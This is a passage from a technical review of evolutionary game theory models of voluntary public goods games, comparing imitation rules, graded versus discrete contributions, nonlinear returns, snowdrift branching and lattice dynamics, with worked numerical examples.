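| Participation | d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)*w*(*r* − 1)(*f* − *c*_Q) | d*p*/d*t* = *w*(*r* − 1)(*c* − *c*_Q) |

The factors *f*(1 − *f*) and *p*(1 − *p*) are the variances of traits that are either 0 or 1, with averages *f* and *p*. Under proportional imitation, a trait's average changes in proportion to its variance among players. This variance shrinks to zero as players become alike, so the average changes slowly near 0 and 1. In the graded model, exploration supplies the variation, which the equations treat as constant. The graded equation for effort has an extra *p* because a player's effort matters only when that player joins, whereas a cooperator always joins.

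These factors determine whether cooperation recovers after participation has collapsed. When contributions are 0.3 and participation is 10 percent, groups are small and contributing raises a player's own payoff. For every percentage point that participation then falls, the cooperators' share of participants rises by about 2.5 points in the type game, while effort rises by only about 0.1 points in the graded game. At 1 percent participation, the increases are 26 and 0.01 points. The cooperators' share in the type game therefore always returns above one half before participation reaches zero, which makes joining attractive again, whereas effort in the graded game hardly changes as participation goes to zero.

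This is why every population with all three types cycles at *r* = 3, while most uniform graded populations do not. For example, a population that starts with 49 percent cooperators, 21 percent defectors and 30 percent non-participants cycles forever. Cooperators range from 27 to 73 percent of participants, and participation ranges from 23 to 83 percent. Its uniform counterpart, at (0.7, 0.7), ends with nobody joining.

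When players copy types, the mix of types in the population oscillates, whereas when they copy graded traits, each player's own behaviour oscillates. *The Effect of a Random Drift on Mixed and Pure Strategies* (2007) notes that theorists usually regard populations of pure and mixed strategists as equivalent under replicator dynamics if each action is equally common in both. In the voluntary game, two such populations give a newcomer the same payoff at a given moment but then evolve differently.

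### Copying alone creates nothing new

If the only strategies present are full contribution, free riding and staying out, and players copy without exploring, the graded game is the same as the three-type game. The two models behave differently only because new strategies arise differently in each.

The continuous replicator equation shows what copying does by itself. It follows a density of players spread over all possible strategies, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes, and *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) traces work on it back to Bomze in 1990. The density at each point grows or shrinks in proportion to itself, so a strategy that nobody uses stays unused. Copying is restricted further in the voluntary game, because a player's payoff depends on their traits only through *p* and the product *pc*. It can only multiply the starting density by e^(*ap* − *bpc*)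 and rescale the result to add up to one, where *a* and *b* change over time but are the same for everyone.

Without exploration, an effort level that disappears from the population cannot return, and this can help cooperation. Suppose all players start with an effort and a participation rate between 0.55 and 0.65. Effort is always above 0.5, so joining earns more than staying out. Participation is always above 0.539, so groups are large enough that lower effort earns more. The best available strategy is therefore effort 0.55 with participation 0.65, whatever the mix of strategies, and if anyone has it at the start, it takes over. Everyone then earns about 1.06 permanently, more than the exit payoff. If players also explore in small steps, someone tries an effort of 0.54, the population starts changing again, and its average payoff over a cycle falls back to 1.

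A modeller who allows exploration must also decide how far players can move at once. A population stuck at low effort with nobody joining can recover quickly only through a large jump. Programmers sometimes replace the continuous range with a grid of permitted values. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) suggests this workaround because allowing every mixed strategy makes the number of population states infinite. The grid's spacing sets the smallest change a player can make, so a coarse grid can remove the gradual dynamics the modeller wanted to study.

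### One update under each rule

Suppose a player with an effort of 0.9 and a participation rate of 0.6 has just earned 0.6. The player considers copying a model with an effort of 0.1 and a participation rate of 0.8, who earned 1.4 in another group. The table shows what happens next, and what happens if the roles are reversed.

| Rule | Worse-paid player looks at better-paid model | Better-paid player looks at worse-paid model | Possible new values |
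|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Copies with probability 29% | Never copies | None |
| Fermi rule, strength 1 | Copies with probability 69% | Copies with probability 31% | None |
| Fermi rule, strength 10 | Copies almost always | Copies about 3 times in 10,000 | None |
| Copy anyone who did better | Always copies | Never copies | None |
| Copy the best neighbour | Copies if no neighbour did better than the model | Keeps own strategy unless another neighbour did better | None |
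| Copy a better earner with an error of up to 0.05 | Effort lands between 0.05 and 0.15, participation between 0.75 and 0.85 | Never copies | Close to the model's |
| Move a quarter of the way towards a better earner | Moves to (0.7, 0.65) | Never moves | Between the two players' |

Under proportional imitation, the 29 percent chance of copying is the payoff gap of 0.8 divided by 2.8, following the method of Sasaki and colleagues. A tiny advantage rarely leads to copying, so a nearly uniform population changes slowly.

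*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that at least three different imitation rules lead to the replicator equation, so we can't tell from the equation alone which rule players use. It also shows that a strategy that always earns less than another can survive if players compare payoffs but the rule also favours rare or common strategies. The extinction of contributions in the compulsory game therefore depends on the rule having no such bias.

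Under the Fermi rule, a player copies a model with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*sg*)), where *g* is the model's payoff minus the player's own and *s* is the strength of imitation. When *s* is near zero, the player copies with a probability of about one half, whatever the payoffs. When *s* is high, the player almost always copies a model who earned more and rarely copies one who earned less. *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (2020) treats an S-shaped rule of this kind, proportional imitation and the replicator equation as special cases of one framework.

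The two rules also differ in how often players copy when there is nothing to gain. In a uniform population at *Q*, everyone earns exactly 1, whether they join or not. Nobody then copies anybody under proportional imitation, but half of all comparisons end in copying under the Fermi rule, whatever the strength. Each copy replaces one player's strategy with a duplicate of another's, so at the same exploration rate, strategies should spread much less around *Q* under the Fermi rule. This is an inference from the two formulas that a simulation could easily check.

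*Directed reciprocity subverts cooperation in highly adaptive populations* (Herings, Peeters and Tenev, 2024) gives an example of copying the best neighbour with six players on a circle. Altruists help both neighbours, partial cooperators help one, and egoists help neither. Each act of help gives the neighbour 1 and costs the helper less than 0.25, here 0.2. The players are, in order, two altruists, two partial cooperators and two egoists, and both partial cooperators happen to help the neighbour on their left. The six players' payoffs, in the same order, are 0.6, 1.6, 1.8, −0.2, 0 and 1.

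Each player then adopts the strategy with the highest average payoff among themselves and their two neighbours. The third player, a partial cooperator, earned 1.8, more than anyone else, but switches to altruism. Their neighbour on the right earned −0.2 from partial cooperation, which brings that strategy's average down to 0.8, while the altruist on the left earned 1.6. The second player switches from altruism to partial cooperation because the third player earned 1.8 from it. After everyone has updated, the order is altruist, partial cooperator, altruist, partial cooperator, egoist, altruist.

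Such averaging requires several neighbours to share a strategy. When effort is graded, two players rarely make the same effort, so the rule reduces to copying the best earner nearby, even if that player was just lucky.

Unlike exploration, copying errors happen only when players copy. If error is the only source of new behavior and players copy only those who earned more, a population never changes once nobody joins or everyone is at *Q*, because everyone earns the same. The long drift at the start of Sasaki and colleagues' simulations therefore depends on their treating exploration as a separate step.

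**Moving part of the way** towards another player's trait values creates intermediate values but never extends the range in use. If every player moved halfway towards a randomly chosen other player, the variance of each trait would halve. Clusters of full contributors and free riders would therefore merge unless exploration kept replacing the lost variation.

### When a good payoff was luck

Luck in single-game payoffs averages out under proportional imitation, but not under rules that ignore the size of the payoff gap. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) analyses a rule under which players copy anyone whose realised payoff was higher than their own, however small the difference. Strategies that are strictly worse than another still disappear, so contributions die out in the compulsory game. But a strategy with a higher average payoff does not always grow faster than one with a lower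 average.

When nearly everyone joins the voluntary game and 60 percent of participants are cooperators, cooperators earn 1.04 on average, slightly more than the exit payoff of 1. But a cooperator earns more than 1 only when at least three of the four others cooperate, which happens 47.5 percent of the time. Proportional imitation therefore favours cooperators over non-participants, whereas copying anyone who did better favours non-participants. Loginov conjectures that in rock–paper–scissors games, copying anyone who did better produces the same kinds of behaviour as the replicator equation, but in different games. This fits the earlier finding that *Q* can attract or repel a three-type population when players ignore the size of the payoff gap.

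Luck also matters because players can copy a tendency that did not cause the payoff they envied. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which a player always gets a higher payoff by defecting. In the discrete version, players either always cooperate or always defect. In the continuous version, a player has a cooperation level between 0 and 1 and receives the expected payoff. In the mixed version, the level is the probability of cooperating, and the player receives the payoff from the action taken.

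Each version included bots, players who never change their strategy and in most runs cooperate at a level of 0.9. The other players used the Fermi rule with strength 10. On a lattice where each player had eight neighbours, bots reduced cooperation among the other players in the discrete and continuous versions when cooperation could survive without them. They increased it in the mixed version. In a well-mixed population of 500, bots increased cooperation in all three versions, but only up to an imitation strength of about 100.

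Si and colleagues attribute the lattice result to bots that happen to defect. In their example, a player with a cooperation level of 0.4 compares the payoffs of a bot, which has a level of 0.9 but has just defected against three cooperators, and an egoist, who never cooperates. If two of the egoist's neighbours cooperated, the bot earned more, and the player copies the bot's level. If four did, the egoist earned more, and the player drops to zero. Players can thus become more cooperative by copying a bot that profited from defecting. The population ends up split between players close to the bots' level and players who never cooperate.

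In the model of Sasaki and colleagues, effort is a continuous strategy, so a player with an effort of 0.4 pays 0.4. Participation is a mixed strategy, so a player with a rate of 0.8 joins with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays out. If joining currently earns 0.6 and staying out earns 1, a participant may copy the high participation rate of a player who usually joins but happened to stay out. Proportional imitation corrects for this on average, because players with low rates stay out more often and are therefore copied more often. A steep Fermi rule may not correct for it to the same extent.

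All this assumes that players can see the numbers they copy. But they can't see a non-participant's effort, and they can judge a participation rate only over many invitations. In the simulations, copiers still receive both numbers exactly, which fits genetic inheritance better than learning by observation.

### Copying both traits or one at a time

In Sasaki and colleagues' model, players copy both traits from one other player, but people might learn how much to contribute from a colleague and how often to join from a friend. The consequences below are inferred from the payoff formula, not simulated.

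Copying both traits from one person keeps their combination intact, so it preserves the covariance between effort and participation on average. A player who copies only one trait ends up with effort and participation rate from different people. In a large population where all strategies earn the same on average, these two values are unrelated, so the covariance shrinks towards zero. After an average of one such copy per player, only about 37 percent of it remains. Genetic recombination breaks up associations between genes in the same way.

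Take the earlier mixture at *Q*, where everyone earns 1: two thirds are full contributors who join 40 percent of the time, and one third are free riders who join 81 percent of the time. After thorough shuffling it becomes:

| Effort | Participation rate | Share of players | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 44% | 1.13 |
| 1 | 81% | 22% | 1.26 |
| 0 | 40% | 22% | 1.13 |
| 0 | 81% | 11% | 1.26 |

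The population leaves *Q* even though average effort is still 0.67 and average participation is still 0.54, because full contributors now join as often as free riders do. This raises the participation-weighted effort from 0.5 to 0.67 and makes joining profitable. Participation starts to climb, groups grow, and free riders begin to gain.

Selection also creates covariance. Frequent participants who contribute a lot do badly when groups are large, which makes the covariance negative, and do well when groups are small, which makes it positive. This effect disappears at *Q*, so it cannot replace the covariance that separate copying removes there. Because *Q* attracts a mixed population only when the covariance is negative, frequent separate copying should weaken the pull towards *Q* and make long-lived clouds of strategies less likely.

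Moving part of the way has a similar effect, since it shrinks the covariance along with the variances. If the mixture above blended completely, everyone would be at about (0.67, 0.54). This is just outside the range from which uniform populations cycle, so participation would eventually collapse.

### Copying within groups and at different speeds

In *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, the two groups play in the same games but copy only their own members. Whether their swings die down, repeat or grow depends on two constants. Cooperators earn the same in either group, and so do defectors, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors grows or shrinks by the same factor in both. If it starts 3.85 times as high in one group as in the other, it stays 3.85 times as high, and this multiple is the first constant. The second is the corresponding multiple for the ratio of cooperators to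 non-participants.

The three published examples have *N* = 7, *r* = 4 and σ = 1, and the first group contains 70 percent of the players:

| Cooperators per defector, second group relative to first | Cooperators per non-participant, second group relative to first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.85 | 5.19 | Swings die down to a steady mixture |
| 0.33 | 0.46 | Closed loops |
| 0.17 | 1.00 | Swings grow until types nearly vanish in turn |

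In the numerical results, the swings die down if both figures are above 1 and the second is at least as large as the first, or if both are below 1 and the second is no larger than the first. These conditions fail when one group is strongly polarised towards a single type. A higher exit payoff or a lower return factor widens the range of starting points that lead to a steady mixture. The sample size makes no difference above a minimum.

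Group-level imitation does not increase cooperation, because at the steady state the whole population contains the same shares of the three types as at the balance point of the ordinary game. The stability also depends on the two groups staying completely separate. If players occasionally copied someone from the other group, or tried types at random, the groups would become more alike and both figures would move towards 1, where closed loops return. Anyone reproducing the model will find that the payoff formula in the main text divides the pool among everyone invited, whereas the derivation in the supplement divides it among participants only, as the standard game does.

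Players can also differ in how readily they copy. Masuda (2008), in *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates*, proves that in a rock–paper–scissors game with closed loops, the balance point becomes stable once the population contains a fast and a slow group of learners. Unlike the groups above, these two groups copy each other. The proof assumes that players occasionally copy someone who did worse, because otherwise the balance point is not unique.

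Masuda then simulated the optional public goods game with 200 players, *N* = 5, *r* = 3 and σ = 1. Each player received about 50 invitations to play between rounds of copying. When all players copied at the same rate, the swings grew until two types had died out, and usually only non-participants remained. When copying rates varied by up to 40 percent around the average, the swings typically lasted longer, and when they varied by up to 80 percent, all three types coexisted more stably. The swings never disappeared completely, although the theory predicts that they should.

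The proof does not cover the optional game, and the method failed in several other games with cycles. Masuda suspects that it fails when one type becomes extremely rare in each cycle, since different copying speeds do not move the balance point away from the edge. Still, small populations playing the optional game end up with no cooperators when all learners are identical, and people probably differ in how quickly they copy. The wide swings of the standard model may therefore result partly from assuming that everyone learns at the same speed.

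### Intermediate effort on a circle and in a contest

*Naïve imitation and partial cooperation in a local public goods model* (Herings, Peeters and colleagues, 2021) tests whether partial cooperation is a stepping stone between free riding and full contribution. The players are altruists, partial cooperators and egoists on a circle, and they follow the best-average rule described above. In the long run, either everyone is a partial cooperator or nobody is. If nobody is, the population is all altruists, all egoists, or altruists with small pockets of egoists. Some of these pockets stay at two players, and others alternate between one and three.

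Partial cooperators limit the spread of altruism. They even benefit when altruists start in large groups, because a player who helps one neighbour instead of two saves half the cost and still benefits from altruistic neighbours. When everyone is a partial cooperator, players provide only half the help they could.

The 2024 follow-up by Herings and colleagues varied inertia and reciprocity in circles of 60 players, with 1,000 runs for each of 12,312 combinations of settings and starting mixes. Inertia is the probability that players keep their strategy even when another did better. Reciprocity is the probability that a partial cooperator who has just been helped by only one neighbour helps that neighbour in return. Egoists first eliminated isolated helpers, then the surviving clusters of altruists and partial cooperators spread, and finally partial cooperators gained ground on altruists.

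More inertia led to more help at almost every level of reciprocity because it gave helpers time to form clusters. Reciprocity increased help when inertia was high but reduced it when inertia was low, where it strengthened partial cooperators against altruists without reducing the number of egoists. Assuming that everyone updates at every step can therefore affect the results.

The circle has only three levels of help, and no new levels arise. In *Collaborate, compete and share*, Pugliese, Castellano and colleagues (2008) instead simulated players who copy a graded effort. In each round, 10,000 players form random pairs to apply for grants. The half of the projects with the most combined effort each receive one unit of money, and partners divide it in proportion to the effort they held back for negotiating. Anyone whose last application failed has nothing to negotiate and puts full effort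 into the next one. Players occasionally copy the effort of a randomly chosen player with higher accumulated earnings, with a small random error.

From any starting distribution, players formed two clusters, one near zero effort and one of harder workers. Among the harder workers, those with slightly more effort won more grants, so others copied them and the cluster's effort rose. Meanwhile, the cluster near zero gained players. When the harder workers' effort reached about 0.46 and 58 percent of players were near zero, the harder-working cluster rapidly disappeared. The remaining cluster then climbed slowly to a high effort, where it repeatedly split and re-formed.

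When players could also pick an entirely new effort at random, a single cluster was never stable, because someone soon picked an effort that could exploit it. If such jumps were less than about 1 percent as frequent as copying, two clusters formed and collapsed in cycles. If they were more frequent than that but still rare, clusters near 0 and 0.5 persisted together. Selection creates the two clusters in this contest, whereas at *Q* strategies drift apart without any advantage, so the 1 percent threshold does not apply to the voluntary game. Sasaki and colleagues always drew new values close to the old ones, so their simulations do not show what occasional jumps to any effort and participation rate would do.

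## Replacing proportional returns with curved or threshold returns

Proportional returns push effort to its minimum or maximum because the gain from one more unit, *r*/*S* − 1, is the same however much the group has already contributed. Curved returns make the gain depend on the group's total effort, so an intermediate effort can be best. All populations in this section are well-mixed.

### Returns that level off

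Suppose each participant receives *b*(1 − e^(−β*T*)), where *T* is the group's total effort, and pays *k* for each unit of their own effort. The good is worth at most *b* to each participant, and a higher β means that the group gets close to this maximum with less effort. An extra unit of effort brings the contributor about *b*βe^(−β*T*). If all *S* participants make effort *x*, the selection gradient is therefore

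*b*βe^(−β*Sx*) − *k*,

which is zero at

*x*\* = ln(*b*β/*k*)/(β*S*).

Luo and colleagues use this benefit function with *b* = 10, *k* = 1 and β = 1. The first unit of effort then returns up to 10 times its cost, and the return falls to the cost when the total reaches 2.3. The formula gives these results if nobody can contribute more than 1:

| Participants | Stable effort | Total effort | Each participant nets | Most each could net with equal efforts |
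|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 7.65 | 7.65 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 2.30 | 8.23 | 8.50 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 2.30 | 8.54 | 9.02 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.30 | 8.77 | 9.44 |

With three or more participants, total effort stays at 2.3, so newcomers take on part of the effort without increasing the public good. Two participants would each want to contribute 1.15, but the maximum individual effort is lower than that.

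The stable effort is also evolutionarily stable. In a group of five where everyone else contributes 0.46, a player who contributes either 0 or 1 nets 8.42, compared with 8.54 for contributing 0.46. At *Q* in the linear game, both deviations would have earned the same as everyone else's effort. The social dilemma is milder because contributions no longer disappear, but players still contribute less than is best for the group.

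This example changes how the benefit is shared as well as the shape of the returns. In the linear game participants divide the pool, while here each enjoys the whole benefit, as with a street light. If participants instead divide a pool worth 50(1 − e^(−*T*)), five of them again settle at an effort of 0.46 each, but three settle at 0.94 each, so total effort falls from 2.81 to 2.30 as the group grows from three to five. The constant total therefore depends on the good being one that people can share without using it up.

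### When the number of participants varies

In the voluntary game, group size varies, so selection on effort depends on the average return over all possible group sizes. If five players receive invitations and a lone participant gets the exit payoff, the same undivided good gives these stable efforts:

| Participation rate | Stable effort |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.46 |
| 75% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.81 |
| 25% | 1.00 |

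Effort is higher than it would be in a fixed group of the average size. At a participation rate of 50 percent, a participant's group has 3.1 members on average, and a fixed group of that size would settle at an effort of 0.73. At that effort, an extra unit of effort returns 2.3 in a group of two and 0.25 in a group of five. The gain in small groups outweighs the loss in large ones, so players contribute more. If lone participants can also produce the good for themselves, the stable effort at 50 percent participation rises to 0.90.

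Curved returns also make the average payoff from graded effort differ from that of contributing everything with some probability, though the two are equal in the linear game. In the saturating game, five players who always contribute 0.46 net 8.54 each, while five who contribute everything 46 percent of the time net 7.75 each on average, because some groups get far more effort than they need and others get far less.

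### S-shaped returns

Many goods provide little benefit until contributions reach a certain size, and further contributions add little after that. *Dynamics of growth factor production in monolayers of cancer cells* attributes this pattern in biology to enzymes, whose effect usually levels off as their concentration rises, and to signalling pathways, which often switch on abruptly.

Molina and Earn (2016), in *Evolutionary stability in continuous nonlinear public goods games*, prove a general result that covers both saturating and S-shaped returns. They measure contributions by their cost, so a player who contributes *h* to a total of *T* nets *f*(*T*) − *h*, where *f* is the benefit to each member. They assume that *f* rises faster than the cost only when *T* is between two values, *T*_min and *T*_max.

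They rewrite the payoff as [*f*(*T*) − *T*] + the others' contributions. A player cannot change the others' contributions, so if these are large enough to make it worthwhile, the best response is to bring the total up to *T*_max. The only positive effort that can be a best response to itself is therefore an equal share, *T*_max/*n* in a group of *n*. This is why the total stayed at 2.3 in the example above.

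Zero effort is also evolutionarily stable if one player would lose by supplying *T*_max alone. The equal share then remains evolutionarily stable only if a player who withdrew it would lose more benefit than they saved. For a given *f*, large enough groups meet this condition because each share becomes small.

Molina and Earn illustrate this with an S-shaped benefit and groups of six. *T*_min is about 36.2 and *T*_max about 56.9, so an equal share of *T*_max is 9.5. At that effort each member nets 34.9, and one who stops contributing while the others continue nets 27.1. Zero effort is also stable. A uniform population that starts above an effort of 6.0 (*T*_min/6) climbs to 9.5, and one that starts below it falls to zero, so cooperation cannot start from nothing in small steps.

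Unlike *Q*, the equal share resists any proportion of variants whose effort is close to it. The proof does not cover large groups of invaders whose effort is very different.

### Thresholds

A group may also get a fixed benefit if its total contribution reaches a threshold and nothing otherwise. Suppose five players each receive 2 if they contribute at least 2.5 between them. If everyone contributes 0.5, each nets 1.5, and no player can gain by changing only their own effort. But a single free rider makes the group miss the threshold, and the four contributors lose 0.5 each. If contributors cannot adjust their effort, free riders earn more than contributors once they make up more than about 29 percent of the population.

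Deng and Chu (2011), in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, let the efforts of residents and invaders evolve while the shares of the two groups change. Their method needs smooth returns, so they approximated the threshold with increasingly steep power functions. Each function gives a stable effort and an unstable one, and both approach the threshold as the function steepens. When a few free riders invaded a population at the stable effort, the contributors' own effort fell to zero, faster than contributions had disappeared in the linear game.

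Deng and Chu found a stable effort above half the maximum when the benefit was S-shaped and the return was high enough. The outcome of the invasion reversed, and the free riders' effort rose until it matched the residents'. At low returns, effort still went to zero.

They conclude that S-shaped returns may be a better model of cooperation than linear or threshold returns. Their results support a narrower claim, since a steep enough S-shaped curve is almost a threshold. A gradual curve protects cooperation because a group with one free rider loses only part of the benefit.

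When the benefit depends on the lowest contribution, the main problem is coordination. Li, Cong and Wang (2018), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games*, study pairs in which each player receives the lower of the two efforts, minus κ times their own. Any effort level shared by both players is a Nash equilibrium, because raising effort alone adds no benefit and lowering it loses more than it saves.

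In one model, selection is weak and players sometimes switch to an effort drawn at random from the whole range. If these switches are rare, the most common effort is 1 when κ is below one half and 0 when κ is above it. If they are frequent, the most common effort approaches 1 − κ. Intermediate effort can therefore result from frequent random switching as well as from curved returns.

### When a uniform population splits

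Curvature can also produce high and low contributors, as in the continuous snowdrift game. Two players share the benefit of their total effort, *B*(*x* + *y*), and each pays a cost, *C*, for their own effort. The name comes from two people stuck behind a snowdrift, each of whom would rather shovel alone than stay stuck but would prefer the other to do the work. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, found that a uniform population in this game often splits into cooperators who invest a lot and defectors who invest very little.

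Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, gives parameters for five outcomes, with *s* for the pair's total effort and *x* for a player's own:

| Benefit | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7*s* − 1.5*s*² | 8*x* − *x*² | Effort falls to 0 |
| 7*s* − 1.5*s*² | 2*x* − *x*² | Effort rises to 1 |
| 7*s* − 1.5*s*² | 4.6*x* − *x*² | Effort settles at 0.6 |
| 3.4*s* − 0.5*s*² | 4*x* − 1.5*x*² | Effort moves away from 0.6, to 0 or 1 |
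| 6*s* − 1.4*s*² | 4.56*x* − 1.6*x*² | Effort reaches 0.6, then the population splits |

The selection gradient is zero at an effort of 0.6 in the last three cases, so the position of the zero alone does not determine what happens there. In the case where the population splits, everyone earns 3.024 when all efforts are 0.6. Rare variants with efforts of 0.4 and 0.8 each earn 3.032, so selection favours both lower and higher effort at once.

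Whether the population branches at the intermediate effort depends on *b*₂ and *c*₂, the coefficients of the squared terms in the benefit and the cost. The population approaches this effort if 2*b*₂ < *c*₂, and variants can invade it there if *c*₂ < *b*₂. The first condition has 2*b*₂ because the total rises by two units when the whole population raises its effort by one, but by only one unit when a single variant does. Branching requires both conditions, so in this game each extra unit of effort must cost less than the one before. The population in the saturating example does not split because its cost is proportional to effort.

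Two accounts of these conditions contain errors. Hauert's general formula for evolutionary stability counts the benefit's curvature twice, and EvoLudo lists the branching condition under stable attractors. For quadratic functions, the correct condition for evolutionary stability is *b*₂ < *c*₂.

The two branches end at the extremes with quadratic functions, but not always with others. EvoLudo also simulates a saturating benefit with a logarithmic cost. With these functions, the upper branch stopped at an effort of about 2.1, well short of the maximum, and a population that started with very little effort fell to zero without splitting.

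### Small steps can lead to the worse outcome

If players can choose only full or zero effort, the snowdrift game leads to a stable mixture of the two types. Sasaki and Okada (2015) show in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* that when effort can change in small steps, this mixture survives if the conditions for branching hold. If the intermediate effort is evolutionarily stable instead, the two types evolve towards it and merge, though one may die out before the other reaches it.

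Merging is possible over a wider range of parameters than branching. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, the mixture always merges. Players end up contributing equally because unequal contributions earn less, not because anyone in the model cares about fairness, though Sasaki and Okada describe this as helping "social inequity aversion".

They simulated merging and branching with 10,000 players, using the parameters in the first two rows below. The payoffs, and the third example, follow from their formulas:

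| Benefit | Cost | Mixture: average effort and payoff | Everyone alike: effort and payoff | Small steps lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7*s* − 1.7*s*² | 4.6*x* − *x*² | 0.50 and 2.65 | 0.50 and 3.25 | Everyone alike |
| 6*s* − 1.4*s*² | 4.8*x* − 1.6*x*² | 0.50 and 2.30 | 0.50 and 2.60 | The mixture |
| 7.9*s* − 0.8*s*² | 4.6*x* + *x*² | 0.94 and 6.66 | 0.63 and 5.42 | Everyone alike |

Small steps lead to the higher payoff only in the first example. At the same average effort, equal contributions give everyone a higher payoff here than a mix of free riders and full contributors does, because pairs of free riders produce nothing and pairs of full contributors gain little from their last units of effort.

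The third example shows why a graded choice can reduce cooperation. A player whose partner contributes fully gains only 0.10 by switching from full effort to none, so free riders remain rare when those are the only options. Cutting effort from 1 to 0.9 gains 0.17, because the last units of effort reduce the player's payoff the most. Once others do the same, a further cut also raises a player's payoff, and this continues until effort reaches 0.63. Sasaki and Okada found parameter regions where gradual evolution lowers average effort, average payoff or both.

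### Returns that depend on the number of cooperators

Returns also become nonlinear when the return factor varies with the number of cooperators in the group. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, for a finite population of full contributors and free riders. They assume that exploration is rare and that payoffs only weakly influence copying. They find that, under these assumptions, only the return factor in a group made up entirely of cooperators matters.

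Let *r*(*j*) be the return factor with *j* cooperators in a group of *n*. A free rider grouped with *j* cooperators receives *jr*(*j*)/*n*. A cooperator grouped with *j* other cooperators receives (*j* + 1)*r*(*j* + 1)/*n*, minus the cost of 1. Under weak selection in a large population, every value of *j* from 0 to *n* − 1 gets equal weight. Adding up the differences between the cooperator's and free rider's payoffs cancels every return except *r*(*n*) and leaves *r*(*n*) − *n*. Cooperation is therefore more common than free riding if *r*(*n*) exceeds *n*.

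In a population of 100 with groups of five, the exact threshold is 5.21. Wang and colleagues confirmed it in simulations with several kinds of returns, including one where the return factor stays at 1.1 until all five players cooperate. In that case, a lone cooperator gets back only 22 percent of the contribution, yet cooperation can still become the more common behaviour.

The advantage is small under the paper's assumptions. With *r*(5) = 6 and the selection strength used in the simulations, 0.01, the formula gives 54 percent cooperators. The result also does not carry over to graded effort. A population that changes its effort in small steps responds to the return at its current effort, so it may not reach a high return at full cooperation if raising effort along the way lowers the contributor's payoff.

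*Evolution of noisy learning in games* examines how players' sensitivity to payoffs could evolve in public goods games with linear, diminishing and threshold returns. Depending on the payoffs, this sensitivity increases without limit, settles at a finite level or branches.

### Curved returns with the option to stay out

Brännström, Gross and others have studied graded contributions in groups of varying size, as Molina and Earn note, but group size in those studies does not necessarily vary because players choose whether to take part. Sasaki and Okada named optional participation as a subject for further work. The following results are predictions from the payoff formulas, not from simulations, and they assume that effort and participation evolve as in the voluntary game.

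The first case is the undivided saturating good with five invited players. Once effort has settled, a participant nets between 7.65, when hardly anyone joins, and 8.54, when everyone does. Joining becomes more attractive as participation rises because more people share the cost. If σ is below 7.65, participation rises to 100 percent, and if σ is above 8.54, it falls to zero. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point. There are no cycles, and the option to stay out does not raise effort.

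If participants divide the pool, the option does help. Let the pool be worth 10(1 − e^(−*T*)), with five players invited and a cost of 1 per unit of effort. Under compulsory participation, effort settles at 0.14 and each player nets 0.86. With the option to stay out, the balance points are:

| Exit payoff (σ) | Participation rate | Effort | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 0.17 | 1 |
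| 1.5 | 70% | 0.30 | 1.5 |

Unlike *Q* in the linear game, these balance points attract nearby uniform populations. Two effects that are absent at *Q* dampen the swings. Each increase in effort reduces the gain from a further increase, and each new participant reduces everyone's share, which makes joining less attractive.

At such a balance point, a variant with a different effort earns strictly less when it joins, so full contributors and free riders should not drift apart as they do around *Q*. Participation rates can still drift, since joining and staying out earn the same. Players again earn only the exit payoff, but now steadily. A higher exit payoff raises effort and lowers participation.

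## Graded effort on a lattice when everyone must take part

In a well-mixed population, contributors and free riders meet the same mix of partners, so effort falls to zero in the compulsory linear game whenever *r* is below the group size. On a lattice, players interact with and copy only their neighbours. Contributors therefore tend to have other contributors as neighbours, and effort can rise at values of *r* that would drive it to zero in a well-mixed population. For groups of five, the threshold above which effort rises drops from *r* = 5 to *r* = 3.57 under one updating rule but stays at 5 under another.

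### How clusters shelter contributors

On a square lattice each player has four neighbours. In the usual set-up each player organises a game with these neighbours and joins the four games that the neighbours organise, so everyone plays in five overlapping groups of five and earns the average payoff across those five games.

When a player copies a neighbour, two adjacent players become alike. Repeated copying turns a random mixture into patches, and only players near the edge of a patch deal with the other type. Counting the contributors in each group gives the payoffs of a full contributor and the free rider next door. With linear returns and *r* = 4 they are:

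| Arrangement | Contributor earns | Adjacent free rider earns | Contributor is ahead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contributor among free riders | −0.20 | 0.32 | *r* > 8.33 |
| One free rider among contributors | 2.68 | 3.20 | *r* > 8.33 |
| Straight edge between two large blocks | 1.88 | 1.12 | *r* > 2.27 |

A lone contributor therefore disappears, while a compact block of contributors can expand. A lone free rider inside such a block does well at first, but as others copy it, free riders soon become neighbours and earn less. The edges of actual blocks are ragged, so the return factor that contributors need lies between these extremes.

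The same arithmetic applies to graded effort. If one block makes an effort of 0.6 and the other 0.5, the lower-effort players take the place of the free riders. The payoff gap at the edge then has the same sign as the gap between full contributors and free riders, but is a tenth as large.

### The switch at *n*²/(*n* + 2)

Luo and colleagues analysed graded effort on networks where everyone has *k* neighbours, so groups have *n* = *k* + 1 members. They used death–birth updating, in which a random player dies and the neighbours compete for the empty site with chances proportional to their birth rates, which rise with payoff. In cultural terms, a random player drops their strategy, whatever it was earning, and copies a neighbour, favouring more successful ones.

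Whether a rare variant spreads depends on who its neighbours are, and there are far too many possible arrangements to track. Luo and colleagues therefore used the pair approximation, which follows only the share of variants in the population and the probability that a variant's neighbour is also a variant. It ignores any further correlation between players. While variants are rare, this probability quickly settles at about 1/(*k* − 1), or one third for *k* = 4 neighbours. In a well-mixed population it would be zero.

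Counting places in groups gives the size of this advantage. Suppose a resident has died and one of its four neighbours is a variant.

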